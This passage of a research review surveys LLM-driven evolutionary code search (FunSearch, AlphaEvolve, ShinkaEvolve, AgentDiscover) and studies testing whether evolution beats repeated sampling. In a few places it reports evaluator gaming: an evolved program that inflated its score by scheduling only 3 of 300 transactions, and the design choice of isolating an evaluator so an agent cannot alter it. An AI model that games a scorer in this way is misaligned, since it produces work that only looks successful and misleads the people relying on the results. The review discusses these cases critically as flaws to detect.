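| 1,000 | 100 | 4.87% | 3.78% | 2.24% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 4.08% | 0.80% | 0.80% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4.09% | 0.33% | 0.61% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 4.50% | 6.75% | 2.13% |
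| 5,000 | 500 | 3.91% | 1.47% | 0.78% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 3.95% | 0.74% | 0.61% |

During the search, Evolution of Heuristics scored its candidates only on instances with 5,000 items and a capacity of 100. Its rule and the FunSearch rule did equally well on those instances. Its rule did better on most of the others, and the FunSearch rule did worse than best fit on the smallest instances with a capacity of 500. This compares one finished rule from each system, so it is stronger evidence about these two rules than about the methods in general.

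The same study shows how a narrow test set can mislead a search. One variant of the system used only the prompt that asks for something as different as possible. Its final rule had an excess of only 0.99% with 5,000 items and a capacity of 100, but 55.48% with a capacity of 500. The evaluator could not detect the problem because it never tested that larger capacity.

The descriptions seem to help. In three runs with 5,000 items, the full system averaged an excess of 0.66%, compared with 2.57% for a version that evolved only code and 2.13% for a version whose prompts contained only descriptions. Three runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the worst run of the full system (0.68%) was better than the best code-only run (1.25%). FunSearch reached a similar level without descriptions, but it used hundreds of times as many calls. Descriptions may therefore make a search more efficient without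 being essential.

This seems to conflict with the Contexto experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which a model's reasons for its guesses did not improve later guesses. The order may explain the difference, since the models in Contexto justified words they had already chosen, while in Evolution of Heuristics the description comes before the code and can serve as a plan. A plan for a program also contains more usable information than a reason for guessing a word. No experiment has separated these explanations.

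Existing human and machine knowledge also helped. When Liu and colleagues added the FunSearch rule to the starting population, the average excess fell from 0.66% to 0.55%.

### AlphaEvolve: larger programs and stronger models

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov and colleagues introduced in May 2025, keeps FunSearch's basic cycle but changes most of its parts.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | One Python function of up to 20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
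| Model calls | Millions | Thousands |
| Models | Small and fast, with no benefit from larger ones | The strongest available, alongside faster ones |
| Prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, their scores and outputs, instructions, and sometimes research papers |
| Evaluation | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Aim | One score | One or several scores |

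The user marks the blocks of code that may change, and the rest stays fixed. The model usually returns a list of edits rather than a rewritten file, and each edit gives a passage to find and the text that should replace it. The original version used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. Google DeepMind (2025) described this as a combination of breadth and depth.

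The system can put candidates through tests of increasing difficulty, so that it spends little time on weak ones. AlphaEvolve can keep its stored programs varied by using islands or MAP-Elites, a method that sorts programs by features such as length and keeps the best of each kind. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), these methods balance such features against the evaluator's scores.

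Fewer model calls do not necessarily mean less computation, because part of the computation shifts from the language model to running the programs it writes. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing time evaluating a single candidate.

AlphaEvolve also performed better with stronger underlying models in the team's ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. The same team reports that FunSearch gained nothing from larger models. A model may therefore need little understanding to produce useful variations of a ten-line function, but more for a file of several hundred lines, where a useful change has to fit with much more existing code.

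Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction for about 75% of them and found a better one for about 20%. Many of the matched constructions probably can't be improved.

The most famous result concerns matrix multiplication. The usual method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Treating a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 arrangement of smaller matrices and using Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve evolved a search algorithm that found a procedure with 48, which works for matrices of complex numbers. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) presented a version that does not need complex numbers.

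According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, the team tested AlphaEvolve on 54 matrix sizes, including the 4 × 4 case. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 sizes, improved on it for 14, and fell short for the other two.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve on its own computers, where a better score means lower costs. Google Cloud reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faster version of one component cut Gemini models' training time by 1%.

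Other developers have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which is open source, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems, although the two systems did not have the same computing budget. The basic method evidently does not depend on Google's software.

### The study of 67 problems

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers all 67 problems that its researchers tried, including some they attempted only briefly, so it documents failures more fully than the white paper, which does not describe every attempt in detail. AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours.

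For most problems, the researchers used a method they call search mode, in which the model writes programs that look for solutions rather than programs that describe one. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. A single call to the model can therefore start an automatic search through millions of constructions. Programs that search broadly tend to score best early on, while those that make fine adjustments tend to do better later.

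Search mode makes the language model's contribution harder to identify. The model designs the search methods, but conventional computation does most of the trial and error, and each new program starts from the best construction found so far. The result may come from a long chain of specialised programs, none of which could have produced it alone.

In generalizer mode, the model has to write one program that works for every size of a problem. The evaluator scores it on a range of sizes. This is more difficult, but it can lead to a formula, as it did for the Kakeya sets described earlier. In three dimensions, with p possible values for each coordinate, AlphaEvolve found a set of size

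p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 13, that is 697 of the 2,197 points. The best earlier formula had the same first two terms but was less exact about the rest, so this is a refinement and not a major advance.

Giving the model less information sometimes led to more general programs. When the researchers wanted a construction for all sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve its best earlier solutions for small sizes only. This seems to have made it more likely to find a pattern instead of adjusting to particular cases.

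The study also compared models on a relatively simple problem: how evenly a function's overlap with its own mirror image can be spread out. The stronger model cost about 15 times as much for input text and 30 times as much for output text, but the cheap model needed about twice as many calls. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model reached the same result for between a seventh and a fifteenth of the price. Across many runs, beating the published record with the cheap model cost a few dollars.

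On a harder problem, the cheap model could not produce the most elaborate constructions. But some experiments did better when they occasionally used a weaker model alongside the strongest one, perhaps because it suggested different approaches.

Another experiment varied the number of parallel threads, each of which calls the model and tests programs partly on its own. AlphaEvolve beat the record much sooner with 20 threads than with two, but it made more calls in total. The higher total would be expected if later calls benefit from earlier results, since calls made at the same time can't use each other's results. With independent sampling, the total number of calls needed would be about the same either way. However, the data were noisy, and the benefit could come from passing on the best construction instead of from evolving the programs.

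Advice from people greatly improved AlphaEvolve's results. One problem was to make a Nikodym set as small as possible in a plane with q² points. For every point in the plane, such a set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, which is far more when q is large. It immediately came much closer to that figure and eventually reached it.

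The hint gave only the size of the solution, not the method. But it came from a published result, so nobody could have given it with confidence for an open problem. The researchers also report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert on the problem used it. They conclude that it is good at finding constructions that are within reach of current mathematics but that nobody has had time to work out, and that it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

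### Recent results and the human contribution

AlphaEvolve has since moved into wider use. In a report from May 2026, the AlphaEvolve team describes applications in many fields:

- In genomics, it improved a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which reduced errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.
- In power-grid planning, it raised the share of cases in which a neural network finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.
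- In quantum computing, it suggested circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier optimised ones.
- In mathematics, it improved lower bounds for Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable.

The figures compare the new programs with earlier ones. They show that AlphaEvolve can improve real systems, but not whether another method would have done as well with the same effort. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced AlphaEvolve's general release in July 2026.

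Setting up such an application can take much longer than the few hours reported for the 67 problems. A user has to provide a description of the goal, a starting program and a way to score the results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months refining these and often discovered hidden constraints only after seeing the first results. A mathematical problem from the literature usually comes with a precise definition, which may explain much of the difference.

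We can separate the human contribution from AlphaEvolve's in one result from August 2026, a tighter upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent ω. This exponent describes how the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows with n. The usual method takes about n³ steps, and Strassen's takes about n^2.81. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177.

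Earlier researchers had turned the search for such bounds into an optimisation problem. Any set of values that satisfies its constraints proves an upper bound on ω, so a poor optimisation method can produce a weak bound but not a false one. The cap set skeleton gives a similar guarantee. Lastly, the team rigorously certified the new bound.

Most of the improvement came from people. The researchers reformulated the problem so that computers could handle a larger version of it, with about 7 million adjustable values instead of 25,000. They also designed a new optimisation method based on techniques from machine learning. These steps together lowered the bound by about 0.000097. AlphaEvolve then modified the optimisation method, which lowered the bound by a further 0.000065, or about 40% of the total improvement.

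The gain is tiny in practice. Even for matrices with a billion rows, reducing the exponent by 0.000162 lowers n^ω by only about 0.3%. But progress on this problem has been slow, and the previous improvement, in 2025, was similar in size. The 40% also depends on the order of the work, because AlphaEvolve started from a method that experts had already designed. The result doesn't show how far AlphaEvolve would have got from a simpler starting program, or how much further the experts could have gone without it.

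## Whether evolution adds anything to repeated sampling

Premise 4 is that feeding the best survivors back to the model produces progress that sampling alone would not. Researchers test this by comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling. Some papers call the independent sampling a "standalone" model, but an evaluator still scores every answer and the researchers keep the best one. Because both methods use an evaluator, these experiments measure how much evolution helps once an evaluator is in place, and they can't show how much the evaluator itself improves on the model alone.

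The simplest evolutionary method, greedy search, always gives the model the best program so far and asks for a better one. More complex frameworks such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve add islands and other ways of keeping the search varied. Greedy search already satisfies premise 4, so if it does as well as a full framework, feedback is useful but most of what the framework adds is unnecessary.

### Early evidence for evolution

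The FunSearch team removed parts of its system one at a time and measured the effect on a single task. The task was to find a full-sized symmetric admissible set in 15 dimensions, which has 3,003 vectors. The team ran each version five times, with up to about 2.5 million programs per run.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Full system | 2 of 5 |
| One earlier program in each prompt instead of two | 1 of 5 |
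| One island instead of ten | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| No evolution | 0 of 5 |

The version without evolution sampled every program from the user's original prompt. Its failure alone is weak evidence that evolution helps. If both versions were equally likely to succeed, and two of their ten combined runs succeeded, both successes would come from the full system 22% of the time. Replacing Codey with StarCoder, an open model, also lowered the number of successful runs from two to zero. The average size of the largest sets is more informative, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues concluded from it that evolution and the skeleton were particularly important.

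The team also tried evolution with random code edits instead of a language model. They adjusted the edits by hand so that the search could in principle rebuild some of FunSearch's best programs. After more than 50 million programs, every run had levelled off at least 240 vectors short of the full set. This was still better than the team had expected, which they credit to the skeleton and the evolutionary process.

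*Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a broader test, with nine models and four problems: the same admissible set, two versions of online bin packing, and the travelling salesman problem. Several of the researchers had also worked on Evolution of Heuristics. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 wrote up to 100,000 heuristics from the same prompt. The top-ranked ones were still worse on average than those from a greedy search with 500 calls. Larger sampling budgets raised the average quality of the top-ranked heuristics but barely improved the best ones.

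Repeated sampling also fell short with larger models. With 10,000 samples each, eight of the nine models ended between 4.2% and 4.6% short of the best known results, averaged over the four problems. GPT-4 did no better than models with about 7 billion parameters. The ninth model, UniXcoder, which is much smaller and older, ended 9.2% short.

The next table shows how far Claude 3 Opus, one of the strongest models of the time, was from the best known result. Each figure is the best of five runs with 10,000 programs.

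| Problem | Independent sampling | Greedy search | FunSearch | Evolution of Heuristics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissible set | 8.89% | 4.50% | 6.99% | 7.69% |
| Bin packing, OR-Library | 6.88% | 5.95% | 6.06% | 6.57% |
| Bin packing, Weibull | 1.44% | 0.62% | 0.63% | 0.68% |
| Travelling salesman | 0.088% | 0.025% | 0.017% | 0.0004% |

Independent sampling comes last in every row of the table, although Zhang and colleagues saw no clear advantage for evolution on the OR-Library instances across all the models. Greedy search roughly matches the full frameworks on three of the four problems, but it is less reliable than it appears in the table. On the admissible set, its average gap over the five runs was 9.39%, hardly better than the 9.79% for sampling, while FunSearch averaged 7.49%. The full frameworks may therefore be more likely than greedy search to produce a good result, even where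 their best result is no better.

### Simple methods catch up

Evolution looked much less impressive two years later, when *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, an open-source framework from Sakana AI, on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models, enough for 500 to 800 rounds of ShinkaEvolve or about 2,000 independent samples.

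The researchers also tried a method between the two, called sequential conditioned sampling. It shows the model three programs from the previous round with their scores, but picks them at random from all those that ran without errors, so better programs are no more likely to be chosen.

| Compared with ShinkaEvolve | Better | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 2 problems | 2 | 5 |
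| Sequential conditioned sampling | 4 problems | 2 | 3 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine problems, but on two of those all the methods got the same result. Sequential conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. Showing the model earlier programs seems to help even without selecting them by score.

Results in other fields support the same conclusion. On ten optimisation problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per problem, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions with a limit of 24 hours each, sequential conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling beat AIDE on only two, even with an added step in which the model repaired programs that crashed.

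One experiment changed the problem instead of the search. The record for an inequality from Fourier analysis was 0.3523, where lower is better. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the study reached 0.3521 by adjusting three numbers that describe a function. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed more terms in the function and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, improving on the record by about 20 times as much as AlphaEvolve had.

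This shows that the way a problem is formulated can limit how good a result any search can reach, and people chose the formulation here. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the searches. With only three numbers to adjust, almost any reasonable method can find the optimum, so the original version of the problem can't separate good methods from bad ones.

### When the evaluator is noisy

Gideoni and his co-authors also studied a task in which the score depends partly on luck. Each method had to design a "scaffold", a program that combines several calls to a small language model to answer questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A scaffold's score came from 30 questions, each asked three times.

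Ninety answers are too few to rank scaffolds reliably. Suppose 50 scaffolds each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly. Each measured score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the highest of the 50 will average about 62%. A search that keeps the top scorer will appear to have found a large improvement, although all the scaffolds are equally good.

Similarly, the accuracy of the scaffolds selected in the experiment fell by more than 10% on the following year's competition. Majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts, lost only about 5% and beat every scaffold the searches found. When the researchers repeated the evaluation ten times, a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating a run of the scaffold from independent sampling, so the two were practically equal.

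The remedy was to retest the highest-scoring candidates, and independent sampling then found a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. Retesting usually exposes scores that were due to luck, but not scores due to a flaw in the evaluator. Gideoni and his co-authors estimate that retesting only the top fifth would take half the resources needed to test every candidate thoroughly.

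### Feedback without the machinery

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested the components of evolutionary search on a much larger scale. They started from greedy search and added one component at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve, an open-source counterpart of AlphaEvolve, and the search part of a system called TTT-Discover. They compared 30 search strategies, using four models and three mathematical problems. The experiments used more than 3.1 million model calls, and every strategy got the same number of calls on a given model and problem.

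No strategy was reliably better than greedy search across the 12 combinations of model and problem. The most promising one worked on the best program 80% of the time and on a random earlier program otherwise. It beat greedy search on a majority of the combinations in 91% of resampled comparisons. But with so many strategies tested, one was likely to look good by chance, and the result was not statistically significant after correcting for this. The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last, beating greedy search on a majority of the combinations in 3% of resampled comparisons.

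Gupta and colleagues started 12 searches, dropped the weakest at three checkpoints and finished only one. This scored 85.8% on average, compared with 84.4% for five complete greedy searches using the same number of calls, so selecting among whole searches helped a little. The study didn't include independent sampling, so its results don't establish whether greedy search is better than sampling.

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, by Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) of Oracle, makes that comparison. Hill sampling is a greedy search. In each round it asks for 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, then adopts the best edit if it scores at least as well as that program. Independent sampling used the same number of calls, each asking for an edit of the original program. Both prompts contain just one program, so the cost per call should be similar.

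The results depended on the problem:

- **Circle packing** asks for 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps and with the largest possible total radius. Hill sampling clearly won. Its best result was 2.635983, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, after about 7,200 calls to a model with 20 billion parameters.
- **Erdős's minimum-overlap problem** asks for a function that overlaps as little as possible with shifted copies of its complement. Hill sampling found the best solution, but independent sampling also did well on average.
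- **Sums and differences of sets** asks for a set of whole numbers with many distinct differences and few distinct sums. The methods performed about equally, and none came close to AlphaEvolve's score.

On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried showing the model several programs, choosing programs for variety, keeping separate populations and returning each program's output. None of these additions significantly improved the results, and most made them worse. But with only three runs per method, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

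The search methods may have tied on the sets problem because of how people set it up. The starting program searched only among numbers below 250, while the best known sets are sparse and can contain numbers in the millions, and no search method made up for this misleading start. The researchers later removed the program and told the model what good solutions look like. They also changed the model and the time limit. The best score then rose from about 96% of AlphaEvolve's to 99%.

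Elaborate feedback can make results worse. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) tested an agent that wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA by following the steps of the scientific method. The agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, test its code and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. In a preregistered comparison, seven of ten versions of this loop failed to beat independent sampling from the same model. The full procedure scored below independent sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The winning version gave the agent only the problem, the required interface and its last attempt. As in the other results, a little feedback helped but more structure did not, though this evidence comes from one task.

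### Counting runs and tokens

Chance can easily decide a comparison between search methods. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested three frameworks on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. On Cloudcast, a task that involves planning cheap data transfers between cloud data centres, the framework EvoX had the lowest expected score for a single run but the highest for the best of 40 runs. Papers in this field usually report one to three runs, so they may rank the wrong method first.

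The extra runs also exposed a flaw in the scoring of one task, as a more extensive search had in IBM's work on quantum codes. In a task about scheduling database transactions, the framework AdaEvolve found a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. The program had scheduled only three of the 300 transactions, but the evaluator never checked whether the schedule was complete.

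A month later, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, the same group (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 evolutionary runs and drew 8,000 independent samples for each task. Evolutionary prompts are longer because they contain earlier programs, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens in an evolutionary search, but only 4,000 to 6,000 in independent sampling. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

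The researchers then compared the methods at equal token cost, after removing the invalid programs they had found. The table shows how far evolution's best score exceeded sampling's. Each range covers the three frameworks, and a dash marks an untested combination.

| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 23% to 28% | 17% to 26% | – |
| Circle packing | 1% to 4% | 1% to 7% | – |
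| Cloudcast | −1% to 5% | – | 53% to 59% |
| Transaction scheduling | 2% to 4% | – | 15% to 25% |
| PRISM (scheduling for AI servers) | about 0% | – | 6% to 15% |

With GPT-5 mini, evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. The other three all involve the Heilbronn problem, which asks how to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that solutions to this problem can be improved in many successive steps, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones.

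They say evolution's apparent advantage is often "an accounting artifact", but their figures only partly support this. Counting tokens instead of programs lowered evolution's average lead from 9% to 7% with GPT-5 mini, and from 31% to 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one case, removing invalid programs had a much larger effect, cutting AdaEvolve's result on transaction scheduling from five times the sampling score to 1.02 times.

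Six times as many samples made so little difference because sampling had nearly stopped improving. The last doubling of the sample count did not improve the result on circle packing and improved no other task by more than 3.6%. The evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended, so the researchers regard evolution's margins over sampling as lower bounds.

A small percentage difference can also decide whether a result is a discovery. In circle packing, the record before AlphaEvolve was 2.634. An evolutionary search that scored 2.636 would beat that record, while repeated sampling that scored 4% lower would reach only about 2.53.

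### Why the results conflict

Differences in how researchers count budgets can't explain the conflict. In Zhang et al.'s experiment, sampling had up to 200 times as many calls as greedy search. At that maximum, even if each greedy call had used six times as many tokens as a sampling call, greedy search would have used only 3% as many tokens in total. Gideoni et al. measured budgets in money, which already accounts for longer prompts.

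The small number of runs accounts for some of the disagreement. The FunSearch team ran each version five times, and Gideoni's team could afford to run ShinkaEvolve only once on each of the nine problems. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve beat sequential conditioned sampling by 2.63598 to 2.63590. But in a separate test with the same kind of prompt, ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in only one of three runs, so another run could have reversed the order.

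Expert advice in the prompt can affect results more than the search method does. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing recommends circles of different sizes, larger ones near the centre, and particular optimisation routines. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found its best result in all three runs. The same advice lowered the scores of the simple methods, from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for sequential conditioned sampling. Gideoni and his co-authors suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct errors their own system tended to make. A paper that compares its system with another's published results may therefore credit the search with gains that came from the prompt.

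The tasks differ in how much a single program can do. In FunSearch's task and in bin packing, the model writes only a short rule inside a fixed skeleton. In many of the newer tasks, as in AlphaEvolve's search mode, the model's program can run a conventional optimisation routine for several minutes. Even an independent sample then includes its own search, which leaves less for evolution to add. Beck and his co-authors saw a particularly large gain when they raised the time limit for each program from 5 to 20 seconds. However, no experiment has isolated this effect, and evolution helped on the Heilbronn problem even though programs can use such routines there too.

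Stronger models could also narrow the gap, because they need fewer corrections. On circle packing, independent sampling reached about 2.53 with GPT-5 mini in the token comparison and 2.632 with Gemini 2.5 Pro in the study by Gideoni's team. But the two experiments used different prompts and time limits, and Zhang and his co-authors had found no benefit from larger models. On Cloudcast, evolution's lead ranged from nothing to more than 50% depending on the model, but the results don't show that the lead shrinks steadily as models improve.

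### Better search rules, or none

Defenders of evolution can argue that a $20 budget is too small for a fair test. Independent sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published result on only two of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on four. For the kissing number in 11 dimensions, both methods reached 438 spheres, far below AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and his co-authors think their findings would hold for larger budgets, and note that ShinkaEvolve's developers spent only about $12 on their own circle-packing run. But AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its setup. Since its code isn't public, outsiders can't test how much of its lead comes from the search.

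Another reply is that existing frameworks are poor examples of evolution. Tanveer (2026) argues in *LEVI* that they lose variety early and then use expensive models to recover it. LEVI deliberately starts with programs that differ in structure, including some with low scores. It then uses a version of MAP-Elites to keep the best program in each group. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. Occasionally, a larger model sees programs from several groups and has to propose one that belongs to none of those groups.

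LEVI got the best score on six of seven systems tasks. It cost $4.50 on most of the tasks, compared with $15 to $30 for the published runs of other frameworks. The saving was smaller on transaction scheduling, where LEVI cost $12.50, compared with $20. In a separate comparison with the same model and budget, LEVI passed the final scores of competing frameworks with as little as a fifteenth of the evaluations.

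These results are evidence that search design can matter, contrary to a strong reading of the study by Gupta's team. But the comparisons were with other evolutionary frameworks, and beating OpenEvolve is a modest achievement if greedy search also beats it. And the factor of 15 comes from transaction scheduling, where the benchmark's standard evaluator accepted incomplete schedules. Tanveer makes a stronger case on cost, because the small model did most of the work.

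*AgentDiscover*, by Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), instead removes the fixed search rules. A coding agent (a language model that can write and run code) decides which earlier programs to read, what to try and when to submit a candidate. A database stores every attempt and its score, and a separate server runs the evaluator so that the agent can't alter it. The argument for this design draws on computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which observed that general methods tend to overtake hand-designed ones as computing power grows. Because the agent controls the search, a stronger model can improve the search as well as the candidates.

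When the frameworks used the same model and could submit at most 100 candidates, AgentDiscover got the best score on seven of 11 tasks and tied for the best on the other four. But the agent can run its own experiments before submitting anything, so it tested more than the limit suggests. Comparisons that account for cost are fairer. In one, the frameworks used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a program for a simulated processor. AgentDiscover reduced the running time to 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best of the four other frameworks reached 1,098 cycles for $118.

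Farahbakhsh and colleagues didn't compare the agent with independent sampling, so their results can't show how much of its success depends on feedback. The results do show that a capable model doesn't need fixed rules for selecting programs. In three of the eight sessions the researchers examined, the agent chose to apply such a rule anyway. It queried the database for the best candidate for each idea, which is how MAP-Elites selects programs. After more than five candidates without progress, starting a new session that could read the database but not the old conversation was more likely to produce an improvement than continuing the old session.

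## Whether the results are new, and what the model contributed

Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a model, an evaluator and an evolutionary search can together find new knowledge. They cite records set by FunSearch, reasoning that a result that beats the best known one on an established open problem is "truly new" and was not retrieved from the model's training data.

### What a new record rules out

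This reasoning works well for the cap set of 512 vectors, because the model had no set of that size to copy. In addition, the previous record was a complex combination of smaller cap sets, and FunSearch was given no method for combining them.

If a program sets a record, the model can't have copied the finished result, but it may have assembled the program from methods it had learned or adjusted the constants in a known one. For example, simulated annealing is a textbook method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that lower the score. A program that runs it for longer than anyone has before might set a record without containing a new idea.

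The FunSearch paper notes that some properties of the 512-vector set are "strikingly similar" to those of the Hill cap, a set of 112 vectors in six dimensions that mathematicians have known since the 1970s. We can't tell from the record whether the model used something it had learned about the Hill cap or whether large cap sets simply tend to have similar structures.

The reasoning also holds only if people have seriously tried to find a better result. If nobody has worked on a problem, the "best known result" is only what a general-purpose method achieves, and beating it may be easy.

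### The Marcus and Davis critique

Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch as the first use of language models to make a new discovery on challenging open problems in science or mathematics. Within days, Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, but FunSearch probably isn’t a milestone in scientific discovery*, called the paper clever but its publicity oversold. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, made these objections:

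- The model did not solve the problem on its own. It did a narrow job inside a larger system.
- Mathematicians had to write specific code for each problem.
- Nothing showed that the problem had been unsolvable, and it was not the biggest one in mathematics.
- The solution probably wasn't very general, and AI had helped mathematicians before.

Marcus recommended a longer review by Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Davis (2024) argues that the model showed remarkably little mathematical understanding. The model only continues a series of functions and is given neither the skeleton nor the evaluator. Davis imagines replacing it with a superhuman mathematician that could solve the cap set problem outright but would have no chance to do so, because nobody would tell it the problem.

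Davis may overstate how little the model knew. The starting function in the FunSearch paper includes a one-line description that mentions the cap set, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues list such descriptions as a way to give the model information. Still, they too believe that the model makes little use of context.

Davis also doubts that the method applies widely. The developers wrote that it "works best" with a fast evaluator, a rich score and a skeleton, and Davis suspects that it works only under those conditions. The paper reports successes on four problems but doesn't state whether the team tried others, so readers can't tell how selective the list is. To judge the importance of the results, Davis compares them with precedents such as the automated prover that settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, in 1996, and sees no clear case that FunSearch contributed more.

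Another objection is to the developers' explanation that the search succeeded because it favours short programs. Davis notes that a program of about 40 lines could find the largest cap set in any dimension by trying every possibility, though it would take impossibly long to run. Shortness alone therefore can't explain why the search found useful programs.

Davis reported in a comment under Marcus's post that some of the FunSearch researchers disagreed with his evaluations but had confirmed that the content was accurate, as far as they had checked.

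One reply to the critique is that whether a construction is correct doesn't depend on how much its source understood. Castelvecchi (2023) quotes Alhussein Fawzi of DeepMind, who acknowledged that the team had not proved its cap set was the largest possible but said it "goes beyond what was known before". These points support the result, but not any claim about the model's mathematical ability.

Davis's own review contains the best evidence that the model mattered. The figures come from the search for an admissible set of 3,003 vectors, the task on which the FunSearch team also tried random edits:

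| Method | Programs generated | Vectors short of the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Starting function | 0 | 1,161 |
| FunSearch, best run | 840 | 468 |
| FunSearch, best run | 88,548 | 75 |
| FunSearch, best run | 1,732,100 | 0 |
| Random edits | More than 1 million | 800 |

The model got further with fewer than a thousand programs than random edits did with over a million. The table shows FunSearch's best run, but luck is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even a model with no information about cap sets could propose sensible changes to a program.

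AlphaEvolve's results answered the doubt about generality. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) accepts that the number and breadth of its problems show that the approach can be useful beyond the original four. Davis also saw "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would help science outside mathematics, but the 2026 results in genomics and power-grid planning have made that judgement out of date. The model in AlphaEvolve is also given much more information about the problem, so Davis's complaint that the model is uninformed applies to FunSearch's design and not to every system of this kind.

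Davis also asked the AlphaEvolve team to publish its failures and how much human work went into each result. The later study of 67 problems partly met both requests.

### What people supplied in FunSearch

Besides choosing each problem, people wrote the evaluator, the skeleton and the starting function, which for bin packing was already the standard rule.

Earlier mathematicians had also worked out how to turn an admissible set into a lower bound on the capacity, which is the growth rate of cap sets. FunSearch only had to find a larger admissible set, and the model contributed nothing to the theory that turned this set into a bound.

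The most valuable human contribution came midway through the project, when the researchers noticed a symmetry in FunSearch's program for 12 dimensions and limited the next search to sets that shared it. The symmetry involves groups of three coordinates spaced four apart, such as 0, 4 and 8.

Davis calls this episode the most interesting aspect of the project and gives 99.99% of the credit for the observation to Jordan Ellenberg, a member of the team and a leading expert on cap sets. That seems too generous, because Ellenberg found the symmetry in a program that the search had produced. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, symmetric solutions are rare, yet FunSearch tended to produce them. FunSearch also had to find the larger sets after the researchers had narrowed the search space. But the program alone would not have led to the later bounds, since nothing in the system could recognise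 the symmetry and rewrite the skeleton to exploit it. Ellenberg told Castelvecchi that he wants to use such systems as a "force multiplier" for mathematicians, not as a replacement, and that describes this case well.

The skeleton may have limited the results as well as helped them. Davis was surprised that the team used the simplest possible greedy algorithm, which fixes every vector's priority at the start. He suspects that a more sophisticated search procedure with a simpler priority function could do better. AlphaEvolve's search mode later let the model write the search procedure.

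### Bin packing on other instances

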